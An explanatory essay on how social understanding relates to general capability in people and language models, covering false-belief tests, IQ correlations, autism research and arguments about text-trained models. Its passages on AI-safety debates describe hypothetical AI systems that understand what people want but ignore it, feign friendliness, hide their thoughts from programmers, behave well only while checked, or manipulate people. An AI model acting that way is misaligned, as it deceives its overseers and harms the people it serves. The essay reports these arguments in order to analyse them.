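# General capability and social understanding in artificial systems

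## What social understanding is, and how it relates to intelligence in people

Social understanding is the ability to work out what other people believe, want, feel and mean, and what a situation calls for. Psychologists have studied it in humans for about a century. In the last few years, computer scientists have started giving versions of psychologists' tests to large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They want to know, among other things, how social understanding relates to general capability, meaning how well a person or a system does across many unrelated tasks. People who are better at one tend to be better at the other, but the link is weak.

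### The parts of social understanding

Suppose a man promised a colleague his draft of a joint report by Monday. On Wednesday she tells him, "Don't worry about the report, I'll do it myself."

A listener who takes this literally learns that he need not worry and that somebody else will write the report. He says "Great, thanks" and crosses the item off his list. He has understood the sentence itself correctly. A socially competent listener infers that she has probably given up on him and is annoyed about it, and he starts thinking about how to repair things.

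Getting from the first reading to the second takes several abilities, one of which is tracking what other people believe. The colleague seems to think that no draft exists. If it is nearly finished and on his laptop, she is acting on a false belief, and the most useful thing he can do is tell her. To see that, he has to keep her beliefs separate from his own. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the general ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people and predict their behaviour from them.

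He also has to read emotion, which here means noticing a flat voice or the lack of a smile. He has to grasp implied meaning too, because her words offer help but may well convey a complaint. Linguists call something that a speaker conveys without saying it an implicature, and the study of how context produces such meanings is pragmatics. If she knew that his daughter was in hospital, the same sentence would be plain kindness, and a grovelling apology would be a slightly odd reply. Finally, he needs to know the norms, such as how late counts as late in this office and whether he should refuse an offer like hers at least once. These norms differ between workplaces and between countries, and he can't work them out just by understanding one colleague's mind.

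Researchers divide social understanding in various ways. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, a survey of tests for such models, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use a list of seven kinds of mental state: beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts (what someone sees or hears) and non-literal communication. The list reasonably leaves out norms, which are not mental states. A person can be strong in one of these areas and weak in another. For example, someone might see at once that a colleague is annoyed but have no idea why.

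If he understands all of it, he may apologise and send her the draft. He may also keep quiet because he is glad to be rid of the work, or decide that she is easy to take advantage of and miss the next deadline too. His understanding is the same in each case, but his social conduct, which is what he does with that understanding, differs greatly. Conversely, someone who has learned to apologise whenever a deadline comes up will behave well here while understanding very little.

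*NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a test of social intelligence for language models, divides social intelligence in a similar way. Social cognition covers taking in and interpreting cues, interaction covers choosing how to respond, experience covers learning from the result, and norms constrain the whole process. But models answer the questions by ranking possible responses from best to worst, so even the interaction items measure whether a model can recognise a good response, not whether it would give that response to a real person.

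### The false-belief task

The most famous test of social understanding measures belief-tracking. A child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is gone, Anne hides the marble in her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move and still believes that the marble is where she left it. The child did see the move, so if she just reports what she herself knows, she will say "the box" and get it wrong. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child with no notion of belief could pass by pointing to where the marble is, and the task would not test whether she understands belief. The experimenter also asks two control questions, where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning, to check that the child followed the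 story and remembers it. A child who answers both correctly but still says that Sally will look in the box has misjudged what Sally believes.

Children can solve this by about the age of four, as Leslie (1994) notes in summarising the early studies. Harder versions involve one person's beliefs about another person's beliefs. Chen and colleagues explain that "Where will Sally look?" is a first-order question, because it requires attributing one mental state, and "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is second-order. Some tests for language models go up to the fourth order, which most adults would want to work out on paper.

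### Do clever people understand others better?

The American psychologist Thorndike gave the question its modern form in *Intelligence and Its Uses* (1920), a magazine article. It proposed three intelligences: mechanical for things, abstract for ideas and symbols, and social for people. Thorndike pointed out that the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman because he lacks social intelligence. He also thought that someone notably good in one of the three would usually be above average in the others, with plenty of exceptions.

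Two features of Thorndike's article have caused problems ever since. He defined social intelligence as the ability to understand and manage people, "to act wisely in human relations", which combines understanding with conduct. He also doubted that a laboratory could measure it. He suggested showing children photographs of women's faces and asking which woman was worried, but wondered whether pictures could safely replace real people, who respond over time.

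His second worry proved fairly accurate. From the 1920s psychologists built written tests of social intelligence. One described social situations and asked the test-taker to pick the most insightful of four interpretations. Murphy and Hall (2010), in *Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity*, recount that scores followed general intelligence so closely that critics asked whether the tests measured anything else. Tests that use faces, voices and video clips overlap less with general intelligence. Murphy and Hall pooled 38 samples, totaling 2,988 people, who had taken both a measure of intelligence or school achievement and a test of judging strangers from photographs or recordings. The average correlation was .19. A later analysis of 133 samples, specifically on emotion recognition, also found an average of .19.

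A correlation of 0 means that knowing one score doesn't help you predict the other, and 1 means that you can predict it exactly. By the usual convention .10 is small, .30 medium and .50 large. With a correlation of .19, if both scores follow the usual bell curve, the best guess for someone with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98 per cent of people, is that they read emotions at around the 65th percentile. Roughly one in three people with that IQ will read emotions worse than the average person does. Many highly intelligent people are therefore below average at reading emotions, even though people with higher IQs tend to be slightly better at it.

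Few studies have tested people with very high IQs. Egeland (2019), in *Emotion Perception in Members of Norwegian Mensa*, compared 63 members of the high-IQ society with 101 other adults. The Mensa members were better at recognising emotions, especially anger. Their scores also varied no more than the comparison group's, which counts against the idea that the average hides a minority with poor social understanding. Mensa members are not a random sample of very intelligent people, so these results are suggestive at most.

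The figure of .19 probably understates the link somewhat. Noise in short tests lowers correlations, and so does testing mainly students, who differ less in ability than the public does. Bryan and Mayer (2021), in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, analyzed 87 studies with more than 24,000 participants, correcting for the noise but not for the reliance on students. They grouped tests by subject matter and measured how strongly each group correlated with the others.

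| Tests compared | Average correlation, corrected for noise |
|---|---|
| Thing-centred with thing-centred (number, space, abstract patterns) | .74 |
| People-centred with people-centred (social, emotional, personal intelligence) | .43 |
| People-centred with mixed (vocabulary, reading, long-term memory) | .36 |
| People-centred with thing-centred | .29 |

Ability with people is therefore partly distinct from other abilities, and it is itself a set of loosely related skills. Tests labelled "social intelligence" correlated with tests of emotional intelligence at only .23, no more strongly than with tests about things. The older social tests were also unreliable, and Bryan and Mayer's correction can only partly make up for this.

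How closely emotional intelligence correlates with intelligence depends on what a test asks people to do. Psychologists often divide emotional intelligence into branches. Perceiving emotions and managing them each correlate with intelligence at about .20, while understanding emotions correlates at .43. Tests of understanding usually ask people to read about a situation and say what someone in it would feel, so they may partly measure reading ability.

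In *On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests*, Hendel and Brysbaert (2026) gave 227 adults four emotion tests, a vocabulary test, a general knowledge test and questionnaires on topics such as empathy, loneliness and social confidence. Scores on the emotion tests grouped with vocabulary and general knowledge. They were almost unrelated to how empathetic or well connected people said they were, and on one test, which uses short video clips of actors, high scorers reported less social confidence (a correlation of −.30). Either people are poor judges of their own social lives or the tests measure something closer to book knowledge than to social skill. Hendel and Brysbaert lean towards the second explanation, but they acknowledge that all their measures of social life were self-reports. Book knowledge cannot fully explain the scores, however. In *Intelligence and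 Sensory Sensitivity as Predictors of Emotion Recognition Ability*, Schlegel, Witmer and Rammsayer (2017) found in 214 people that reasoning ability and sensory sensitivity each explained a separate share of emotion recognition scores.

Evidence on conduct is thinner. Hendel and Brysbaert describe a study in which police officers who were better at reading emotions had fewer incidents involving force over 18 months, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for shift and precinct. The evidence on motives is clearer. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (2013) pooled studies of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and found that their correlation with general mental ability is close to zero. Intelligence therefore predicts almost nothing about whether someone has these traits,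 although it predicts a little about how well they read other people.

### Autism and the 1985 study

Averages over thousands of people can include individuals whose social understanding and general intelligence differ widely. The standard example for forty years has been a study of autistic children, *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, in which Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) gave the Sally and Anne story to 20 autistic children, 14 children with Down's syndrome and 27 preschool children with neither diagnosis. The autistic children were nearly twelve on average, and their verbal and non-verbal mental ages were higher than those of the children with Down's syndrome.

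All the children answered the control questions correctly. On the belief question, 23 of the 27 preschoolers passed, as did 12 of the 14 children with Down's syndrome. Of the 20 autistic children, 16 failed both times, pointing to where the marble really was. General intellectual delay cannot easily explain this, because the children with Down's syndrome mostly passed despite having lower mental ages. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that the autistic children had a specific difficulty with representing beliefs, separate from general intelligence.

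The comparison is still good evidence that success on this one task can separate from general ability, but it has held up less well as an account of autism. Four of the twenty autistic children in the original sample passed, and many autistic adults pass this test and harder ones. The task also depends partly on language. Deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign fluently tend to pass late as well, and nobody takes that as a sign that they lack a concept of mind. In a 2019 review, the psychologist Morton Ann Gernsbacher and the rhetoric scholar Melanie Yergeau collected failed replications and argued that theory-of-mind tasks agree poorly with one another and predict little about autistic people's social lives. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, a look back at the study, adds that autism appears to have many different causes, and that it is unclear why they should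 all lead to one common effect on theory of mind.

In 2012, Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued that misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people runs in both directions. He said that non-autistic people often misread autistic people, but researchers had examined only autistic people's misunderstandings and called them a deficit. He used the term "double empathy problem" for the difficulty that two people with very different experiences of the world have in understanding each other, a difficulty to which both contribute.

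If the idea is right, autistic people should communicate well with one another. In 2020 Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested this by having people pass a story along a chain, each retelling it to the next. All-autistic chains kept as much of the story as all-non-autistic ones, and mixed chains lost more. A larger repeat in 2025, with 311 people, again found that autistic people passed on information as well as non-autistic people, but this time mixed chains did not lose more. So the claim that autistic people communicate poorly in general looks wrong on this measure, while it remains unsettled whether mixed pairs do worse. Either way, Milton's point about method still holds, that a score for social understanding depends on whose minds the test is about and who wrote the answer key.

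### How language models are made, and why the human pattern may not carry over

A language model begins as a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers run text through it, and at every point the function gives a probability for each possible next word (strictly, word fragment). It then receives a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the word that actually came next. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. A procedure then adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. After trillions of words, the result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If a page from a novel ends with the colleague's remark about the report, the base model continues the novel. Whether this stage alone teaches a system much about people is disputed.

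Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Engineers first train it on example conversations that show the desired behaviour. Then people, or other models, compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Much of what users experience as the system's manners comes from post-training. Many recent systems also go through reasoning training. The model writes out its reasoning at length before answering a problem, typically in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the result. Training then reinforces the reasoning that leads to a correct answer, regardless of tact.

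None of this resembles the way people grow up, and the correlations between abilities were found in people. A correlation describes how members of a population differ from one another but does not explain why, and the reason is disputed even for humans. One theory holds that a single general factor contributes to every mental ability. Kovacs and Conway (2019) point out that such a factor is sufficient to explain why human abilities are correlated, but not necessary. The same pattern would appear if different tests drew on overlapping sets of mental processes, such as working memory. Even if two human abilities are correlated because they share a process in the brain, a model may not use a shared process to perform the two tasks.

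How these abilities develop also matters. Everyone in those 38 samples had been dealing with other people for years before learning algebra. A language model learns about quarrels and algebra at the same time, from the same body of text, and its developers then decide which skills get extra training. The link between general capability and social understanding could be tighter in models than in people, since a larger model trained on more text may improve at nearly everything at once. It could also be looser, if developers concentrate the extra training on mathematics. Only testing models can settle the question.

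The test format may strengthen the measured link between general capability and social understanding in language models. Most tests for these models are written, and in people, scores on written tests of emotional understanding correlate more closely with intelligence than scores on other kinds do.

The other difference between people and language models is in their motives. People who read others well usually have a stake in the outcome. They may want friends, fear embarrassment or see something to gain, and these motives connect what they understand to what they do, for better or worse. A language model has had no childhood in which to acquire such motives, and its behavior depends heavily on which answers were rewarded in post-training. Two systems that understand the colleague's remark equally well could therefore reply to her quite differently if the companies that trained them rewarded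 different replies.

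## Would a system trained to model people be socially deficient?

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, usually for other people to read, so it would be a little surprising if the models learned nothing about people. There are still several reasons to expect them to be socially deficient. Some imply that a model will misread people, while others are compatible with a model that understands people very well but treats them badly.

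### The argument from prediction

Suppose a model in training reaches this passage in a novel. Nadia's passport is in her desk. While she is at work, her brother moves it to the safe and tells nobody. At lunch a friend rings to ask whether she has packed. "Nearly," says Nadia. "I just need to get my passport out of the..."

The next word is almost certainly "desk", because Nadia doesn't know about the move. A model that tracks only where things are will predict "safe".

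The training penalty, −log *p*, is measured in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. The penalty is 0.15 bits for a model that gives "desk" a probability of 90 per cent, and 4.3 bits for one that gives it 5 per cent. Suppose the training text also contains an equally common story in which Nadia watches her brother move the passport, so that the right word is "safe". A model that represents both places but not who saw what can't distinguish the two stories. The best it can do is give each word 45 per cent, for a penalty of 1.15 bits each time. A model that tracks what Nadia knows can give the right word 90 per cent in both stories, for a penalty of 0.15 bits. The difference is exactly one bit, which is the information in a yes-or-no answer to whether Nadia knows about the move.

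Training favours keeping track of Nadia's belief because doing so lowers the penalty for prediction errors, so nobody has to program in the idea that people have beliefs. The same is true of any feeling or aim that affects what somebody writes next.

The general idea is that text depends on things it doesn't state. In *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026), a mathematical study of next-word prediction, each document has a hidden context, such as "friends in a bar", which makes "beer" and "wine" more likely even when the last few words don't mention a bar. A speaker can play the same role as the bar:

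p(next word | text) = Σ p(speaker | text) × p(next word | speaker, text)

The sum is over everyone who might be speaking. A model can therefore predict well by guessing who is speaking, including what they believe and want, and then guessing what such a person would say.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) applies this reasoning to whole documents. The internet has no consistent point of view because its authors disagree, but most documents have one author with one set of beliefs. To continue a sentence that starts by claiming rutabagas are sentient, the model has to infer what else someone with that belief would believe, even though hardly anyone has written on the subject.

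Andreas tested the idea on a toy encyclopedia. A third of its imaginary authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and a third believed both sets, despite the contradictions between them. He generated 10,000 short articles without author labels and trained a small network to predict them. Partway through a new article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, it produced that type's statements 89 per cent of the time.

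Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 internal units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether a rating was good or bad. Fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write glowing or scathing reviews.

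Inferring whether somebody likes a pair of trousers is still very different from inferring what Nadia thinks about her passport. Andreas's closest example to her case is a story prompt he gave to a version of GPT-3, in which Pat watches a demonstration of a bowling ball and a leaf falling in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat predicted they would fall together. When it described Pat as new to the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat bet on the bowling ball falling faster, and then explained why Pat was wrong. But that version had already had some post-training, so the example can't show what a model learns from prediction alone. The same model also produced a contradictory story, in which the narrator never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, but her mother always made it for her as a child.

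### Are surface patterns enough?

A model could also lower its penalty with a shortcut. The words "while she is at work" often come just before somebody ends up mistaken. A model that learned to name the old location whenever a story mentions an absence would get Nadia's line and most lines like it right without representing her beliefs.

Earlier models did take shortcuts of this kind. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes how BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. When other researchers added copies of the questions with one part negated, BERT's accuracy fell to chance, because it had been relying on cue words.

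Experiments that change a model's internal state partly answer this question. Andreas describes one in which Belinda Li and colleagues found that models reading laboratory instructions kept track of which beakers were full. When the researchers altered the internal numbers for a beaker so that it counted as empty, the models never went on to write an instruction to pour it out. It's hard to see how a model that only matched phrases would do that, although Andreas allows that someone may yet find a purely grammatical explanation. The result shows that prediction can teach a model to track a situation, but tracking someone's false beliefs about that situation requires more.

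Shortcuts also produce errors. The rule about absences gives the wrong word if Nadia sees her brother through a glass door or he texts her. The more varied the stories in the training text, the more errors a model makes by relying on any one rule. But a model could learn hundreds of rules, and words that depend on a false belief are a small share of all text, so the pressure to do better may be weak. The argument from prediction is a reason to expect some representation of other minds, but we can't tell from it how good that representation will be.

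Some critics object more broadly that a system which only predicts the next word cannot understand anything. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a good case that this confuses the task a system was trained on with what the system is. Brains also learn by predicting what their senses will report next, and few people conclude from this that humans merely predict sensations. The comparison doesn't show that language models understand people, only that their training task doesn't settle the question.

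### What text leaves out

A more specific worry is that transcripts leave out tone of voice, facial expressions and pauses. When the colleague says "Don't worry about the report, I'll do it myself", these provide much of the evidence about what she means.

Bender and Koller made the best-known argument of this kind. They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and understanding as recovering that intention from the words. Text contains only the words, so they argue that a system cannot learn the intentions from it, however much text it is trained on.

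Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus that is very good at statistics taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, but it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that sort of thing. Finally a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, but the octopus can't help. GPT-2, a model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

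The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment can make small talk but fails at engineering problems, roughly the reverse of the cold machine people usually imagine. Bender and Koller explain that small talk mainly serves a social purpose and needs little connection to the physical world. They also think the conversation succeeds mostly because A, the person talking to the octopus, charitably reads an intention into its replies. If they are right, a system trained on text might be pleasant to talk to while understanding very little, so its good manners would be poor evidence that it understood anybody.

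One of the three main replies is that the octopus has more evidence than it seems to. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), a set of teaching materials, includes questions about tides. The octopus feels the same tides as the islanders, so it could notice which words recur in time with them, and perhaps go on to infer facts about the moon and physics. It would have to prefer simple explanations to complicated ones, because otherwise the messages could be about practically anything.

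A more important reply for social understanding is that writers constantly describe the tone and expression that writing leaves out. Novelists often show a character answering flatly, looking away or smiling a second too late, and then explain what the character was really thinking. A model that never hears a flat voice can still learn from thousands of descriptions of flat voices and their causes. It has much less to learn from when people don't bother to write something down, for example because everyone in the room can see it.

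The last reply is that the argument covers only systems that learn purely from text. Bender and Koller say it doesn't apply once the training data link words to something else. Many current assistants also learn from pictures, and human ratings give them some information about whether a reply achieved its purpose. Bender and Koller point out that children learn language by interacting with people and pick up little from television. That's good evidence about children, who hear far fewer words than a model is trained on, but it doesn't show that interaction is the only way to learn language.

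A recent result makes the worry about missing information more precise. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, treat the intended meaning *M*, the context *C* and the utterance *U* as random variables, and split a listener's uncertainty in two:

H(*M* | *U*) = H(*M* | *U*, *C*) + I(*M*; *C* | *U*)

The left side is how uncertain the meaning is to somebody who has only the words. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains once you know the situation, and the second is how much knowing the situation reduces the uncertainty. Suppose the colleague's sentence is equally likely to express annoyance or kindness, and anybody who knew the situation could tell which. Then the left side is one bit, all of it from the second term, and somebody who has only the sentence can't expect to guess correctly more than half the time.

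For more than two possible meanings, Cheng and Cotterell prove that the chance *p* of recovering the right one satisfies

*p* ≤ 1 − (H(*M* | *U*) − H₂(*p*)) / log(*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of meanings and H₂(*p*), the uncertainty about whether the listener has got it right, is never more than one bit. No amount of training raises this ceiling.

They tested the theory on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Chinese speakers can leave out a pronoun when the listener will know who they mean, and did so in a fifth of these lines. The theory predicted a maximum accuracy of about 93 per cent in naming the right pronoun. A crude rule, which copied the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I", was right 85 per cent of the time, and the language models did only slightly better. However, the models were small and were given each line without the dialogue before it.

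That last detail limits what the result shows. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as part of the context, so a model that has read the whole conversation has a higher ceiling than one that has read a single line. The bound also applies to any listener, so a person who reads the colleague's words in a text message and knows nothing else faces the same limit as the model. A written test therefore can't reveal a weakness that comes from missing tone or timing, because the people taking it are missing them too.

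Text also contains little information about consequences. A woman asks an advice column how to tell her sister that she won't be at the wedding, and the columnist replies, but readers rarely find out how the sister took it. A model that learns from such pages learns what people advise, which may differ from what works.

### Predicting people without resembling them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the dangers of AI, argues that a system trained on human writing need not be limited to human ability or turn out fairly human. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) points out that predicting what somebody will say can be much harder than saying it. A man asked to make up nonsense words can say "mongo" without any effort, but giving "mongo" a decent probability in advance would take an extraordinary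 knowledge of that man. Similarly, a furious customer only has to be furious to write her letter of complaint. To predict it word by word, a model has to infer from the opening lines what went wrong, whom she blames, and whether she is likely to threaten legal action.

Yudkowsky concludes that predicting text is harder than being a human. Commenters on the essay objected that this compares a task with a creature. Human life also contains tasks that nobody does perfectly, and predicting text tolerably well may well be easier than living as a typical person. The objection is fair, but it doesn't refute the more relevant claim that training keeps rewarding a model for understanding people better even after it matches the people who wrote the text. That claim doesn't establish how well any real model will understand people, since a person may have spent an hour writing a letter, whereas the model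 has a fixed number of computing steps for each word.

Yudkowsky argues against the other assumption using the example of an actress. If she knows you well enough, she can play you and make exactly your mistakes without being prone to them herself. She can also play a grieving widow without feeling grief. By the same reasoning, a model might predict what grieving or jealous people write without having anything like grief or jealousy. He says it would be surprising if such systems ended up thinking the way humans do.

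The argument undermines the hope that a system which understands people will share their motives and therefore treat them decently. Some readers take it to mean that language models must be bad with people, but the actress is very good with people in the sense that she understands them. A base model picks words according to its own predictions, so if those predictions are good, its writing will look human, warmth and pettiness included, whatever is going on inside the model.

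The kind of person a model resembles depends on how it is set up. Andreas describes an experiment with questions that people on the internet usually get wrong, such as ones about urban legends. With a standard introduction, a model answered about 38 per cent of them truthfully. This rose to 58 per cent when the introduction attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20 per cent when it contained conspiracy theories. The model had the same knowledge each time, but the researchers had given it a different person to predict. Post-training has a similar but larger and more permanent effect, so developers largely choose an assistant's character, though they don't fully control it.

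### The average person and the individual

A model that learns from everybody might learn how people typically react and misjudge anyone who isn't typical. If most people who say "I'll do it myself" are annoyed, the model would assume that a colleague who says it is annoyed too, even if she is being kind.

This is true of a model that knows nothing else about her. In the formula for the next word, the model spreads probability over everyone who might be speaking, so with little to go on, its prediction is close to an average. As it reads more, it concentrates that probability on fewer possible speakers. The network trained on Andreas's encyclopedia settled on one author's beliefs and mostly stuck to them, rather than blending the beliefs of all its authors. People treat strangers in much the same way, assuming a stranger means what most people would mean until they learn more.

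The reply is weaker for people who write little or are rarely written about, because the model has less evidence for its guesses about them. Andreas notes that all the experiments he reviews used English, and he expects worse results in languages with less text. A model might also misread an autistic user the way a non-autistic stranger would, if most of its training text comes from non-autistic writers. Andreas also mentions that the models of 2022 could take in only a few thousand words at a time, which left little room for a person's beliefs and aims. Current models can take in far more, but they are still limited to what their users tell them or what they can look up.

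### The last skill to automate

Researchers who study employment long expected social skill to be among the last things machines would take over. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They named three bottlenecks that would protect the rest: handling objects in cluttered places, creative intelligence and social intelligence. They judged how much social intelligence a job requires by how much it involves perceiving others' reactions, negotiating, persuading and caring for people. By this measure, a dishwasher's job is easier to automate than a public relations specialist's.

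Their reasoning was sensible for 2013. Recognising emotion in real time was hard, and responding appropriately was harder, because it takes a lot of common sense that people can't easily put into words and that somebody would have to supply to the machine. Language models avoided this problem because they could learn the common sense from text that people had written for other reasons.

Frey and Osborne revisited their forecast in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2024). They accepted that AI could now take on much on-screen communication, but they still saw a bottleneck in face-to-face work and in relationships that build up over time. That fits fairly well with the argument about what text leaves out. But employment is poor evidence about social understanding. Patients may want a human nurse however perceptive the software is, and a company may use a chatbot that reads customers badly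 to handle complaints because it is cheap.

Yudkowsky once expected a similar order of events. In a 2016 comment on a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan, he wrote that a general AI would have to be strictly superhuman to pass as human in an hour-long conversation that could probe any human ability. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if AI got that far before the end of the world. The test covers much more than social skill, but the comment shows how late he expected a convincing imitation of a person to arrive.

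### Humans with a part missing

In 1989 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, told an interviewer that the idea of a computer ever holding his title was ridiculous. He asked whether the interviewer could imagine a machine writing poetry or conducting the interview instead. Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and chatbots now conduct interviews.

In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, use "mechanomorphism" to mean reasoning about an AI as if it must behave like a "mere machine", cold, logical and blind to anything subtle. They think Kasparov made this mistake by picturing a chess computer as a human player without intuition, and so expecting it to be bad at whatever humans do by intuition. They compare this to expecting a robot arm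 to fail because it has no blood in it. In 1996 Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against Kasparov, which he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". Deep Blue had no intuition about pawns, but it looked far enough ahead that the sacrifice's long-term effects still influenced its choice of move.

A lack of feelings doesn't show that a machine will be socially clumsy, although that is the usual argument. People often use their own feelings to read others, for instance by wincing when somebody else is embarrassed, so a person without feelings might well miss the embarrassment. A machine may recognize it in another way, such as by having read about thousands of embarrassed people. This only removes a bad reason for expecting failure, and the machine's method still has to work.

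Yudkowsky and Soares are equally critical of the opposite mistake of assuming that an AI will have human emotions. People sometimes make both mistakes at once. For example, the machines in *The Matrix* are supposed to be coldly logical, yet they feel disgust, an emotion, at human irrationality. By the same standard, it would be a mistake to infer fondness from a chatbot's good grasp of feelings.

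### The genie that understands

AI safety writers have their own literal-minded machine, the genie. According to Astral Codex Ten, the field's founders started before any AI systems were worth worrying about, so they had to reason from imagined ones. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes the Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until it gets the result its user specified. In its example, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you ask the device to get her far away from it. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. The device has an emergency button for outcomes you regret, but it avoids any future in which you press it, so when you reach for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes you.

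Yudkowsky used the Outcome Pump, which has no mind and so can't misunderstand its user, to show that wishes leave out nearly everything the wisher cares about. But readers can easily conclude from it that a powerful AI would be dangerous because it would take people too literally. The obvious retort is that an AI too stupid to grasp what "save my mother" means is too stupid to be a threat, and one that does grasp it will save her.

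In 2013 Rob Bensinger, a writer at MIRI, answered that the AI might know exactly what you meant and not care, because nothing guarantees that the part of it that determines its actions refers to the part that knows your wishes. The following year the AI researcher Richard Loosemore called this picture incoherent. He was thinking of a much-discussed scenario in which an AI with the goal of making humans happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip, over their protests. He thought a system clever enough to do that would be clever enough to see that its goal was a programming mistake. In the online discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, one participant replied on Yudkowsky's behalf that the AI would see the mistake, listen to the protests and understand them, but would carry on because nobody had programmed it to want what its programmers want.

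The reply is logically right. People often understand what others feel without caring about it, like the man who understands that his colleague is annoyed and is glad to be rid of the report. But the scenario assumes that engineers write a goal into the machine by hand and that its understanding of people develops separately. Developers of language models instead start with a system that has already learned a lot about people, then reward it for responding to requests as the person intended. That might produce a system that cares about what people mean, or one that only behaves as if it did while its developers are checking. We can't determine which from the logical point alone.

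So the tradition that gave us the literal genie never really predicted a socially inept AI. In the exchange with Caplan, Yudkowsky described an AI that wants only to make paperclips, and the steps that it would take include persuading its programmers that it is friendly and hiding its real thoughts from them. That takes considerable social skill. He and Soares are explicit about this in their supplement: "We're worried that ASI won't care what we want, not that it won't know." (ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.)

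The argument reopened in 2023, when the researcher Matthew Barnett claimed that GPT-4 had made part of the problem look easier than MIRI's writers had suggested. He said it could judge fairly reliably whether ordinary people would approve of an outcome, which gave engineers something close to a usable specification of human values for training or checking other systems. Yudkowsky, Bensinger and others replied that the hard part was getting an AI to want what humans value, and that they had never expected it to be hard to get those values into its picture of the world. Barnett said he was disputing their claim that the specification would be very difficult to write, and hadn't accused them of expecting AI to misunderstand people.

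The two sides didn't settle whether such a specification would remain reliable if a powerful system searched for plans that score well on it. A judge that is right about ordinary plans may be wrong about strange ones, which a thorough search will find. But they had little left to argue about on the narrower question of social deficiency, because both assumed that GPT-4 understood what people ordinarily want.

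### Claims that tests could settle

None of these arguments shows that a system trained on text must be socially inept in every respect, but several support narrower claims, each of which predicts a particular pattern of results.

| Claim | What to expect if it is true |
|---|---|
| Models rely on surface patterns | They pass standard stories but fail when a small change, such as a glass door, alters what a character knows |
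| Text leaves out tone, faces and timing | They match people on transcripts but fall behind when both get the recording |
| Text rarely records consequences | They name feelings well but predict badly how a reply will go down over the following weeks |
| Models know only the typical person | They match the average answers of a group but not those of individuals, even with plenty of detail about each one |
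| Models understand people but don't act on it | They say correctly what somebody wanted and then do something else |

Some critics hold that a model wouldn't really understand people however well it did on all of these. That may be a reasonable view about the nature of understanding, but it implies nothing about how the model will behave. Bender and Koller make a bolder claim, because they expect a system trained only on text to fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

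The claim that a model can understand people without acting on that understanding is the hardest to test. It requires comparing the model's answer when asked what a person wants with its behavior when it has a task to complete in the same situation. A model that fails both tests has misread the person, and extra training in reading people might help. If it passes the first and fails the second, that training would do little to help and could make the model better at manipulating people.

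## What fiction shows and what people expect of machines

Before chatbots, few people had talked to a machine that could hold a conversation, so most of their examples came from films. Many of those films contain something like the cold, literal-minded machine that Yudkowsky and Soares warn against assuming. Researchers have counted the abilities of fictional robots and have separately asked the public what real ones will be like. The public expects machines to be much better at thinking than at feeling. The films are more mixed, and it's far from clear that people got this expectation from them.

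### Six famous machines

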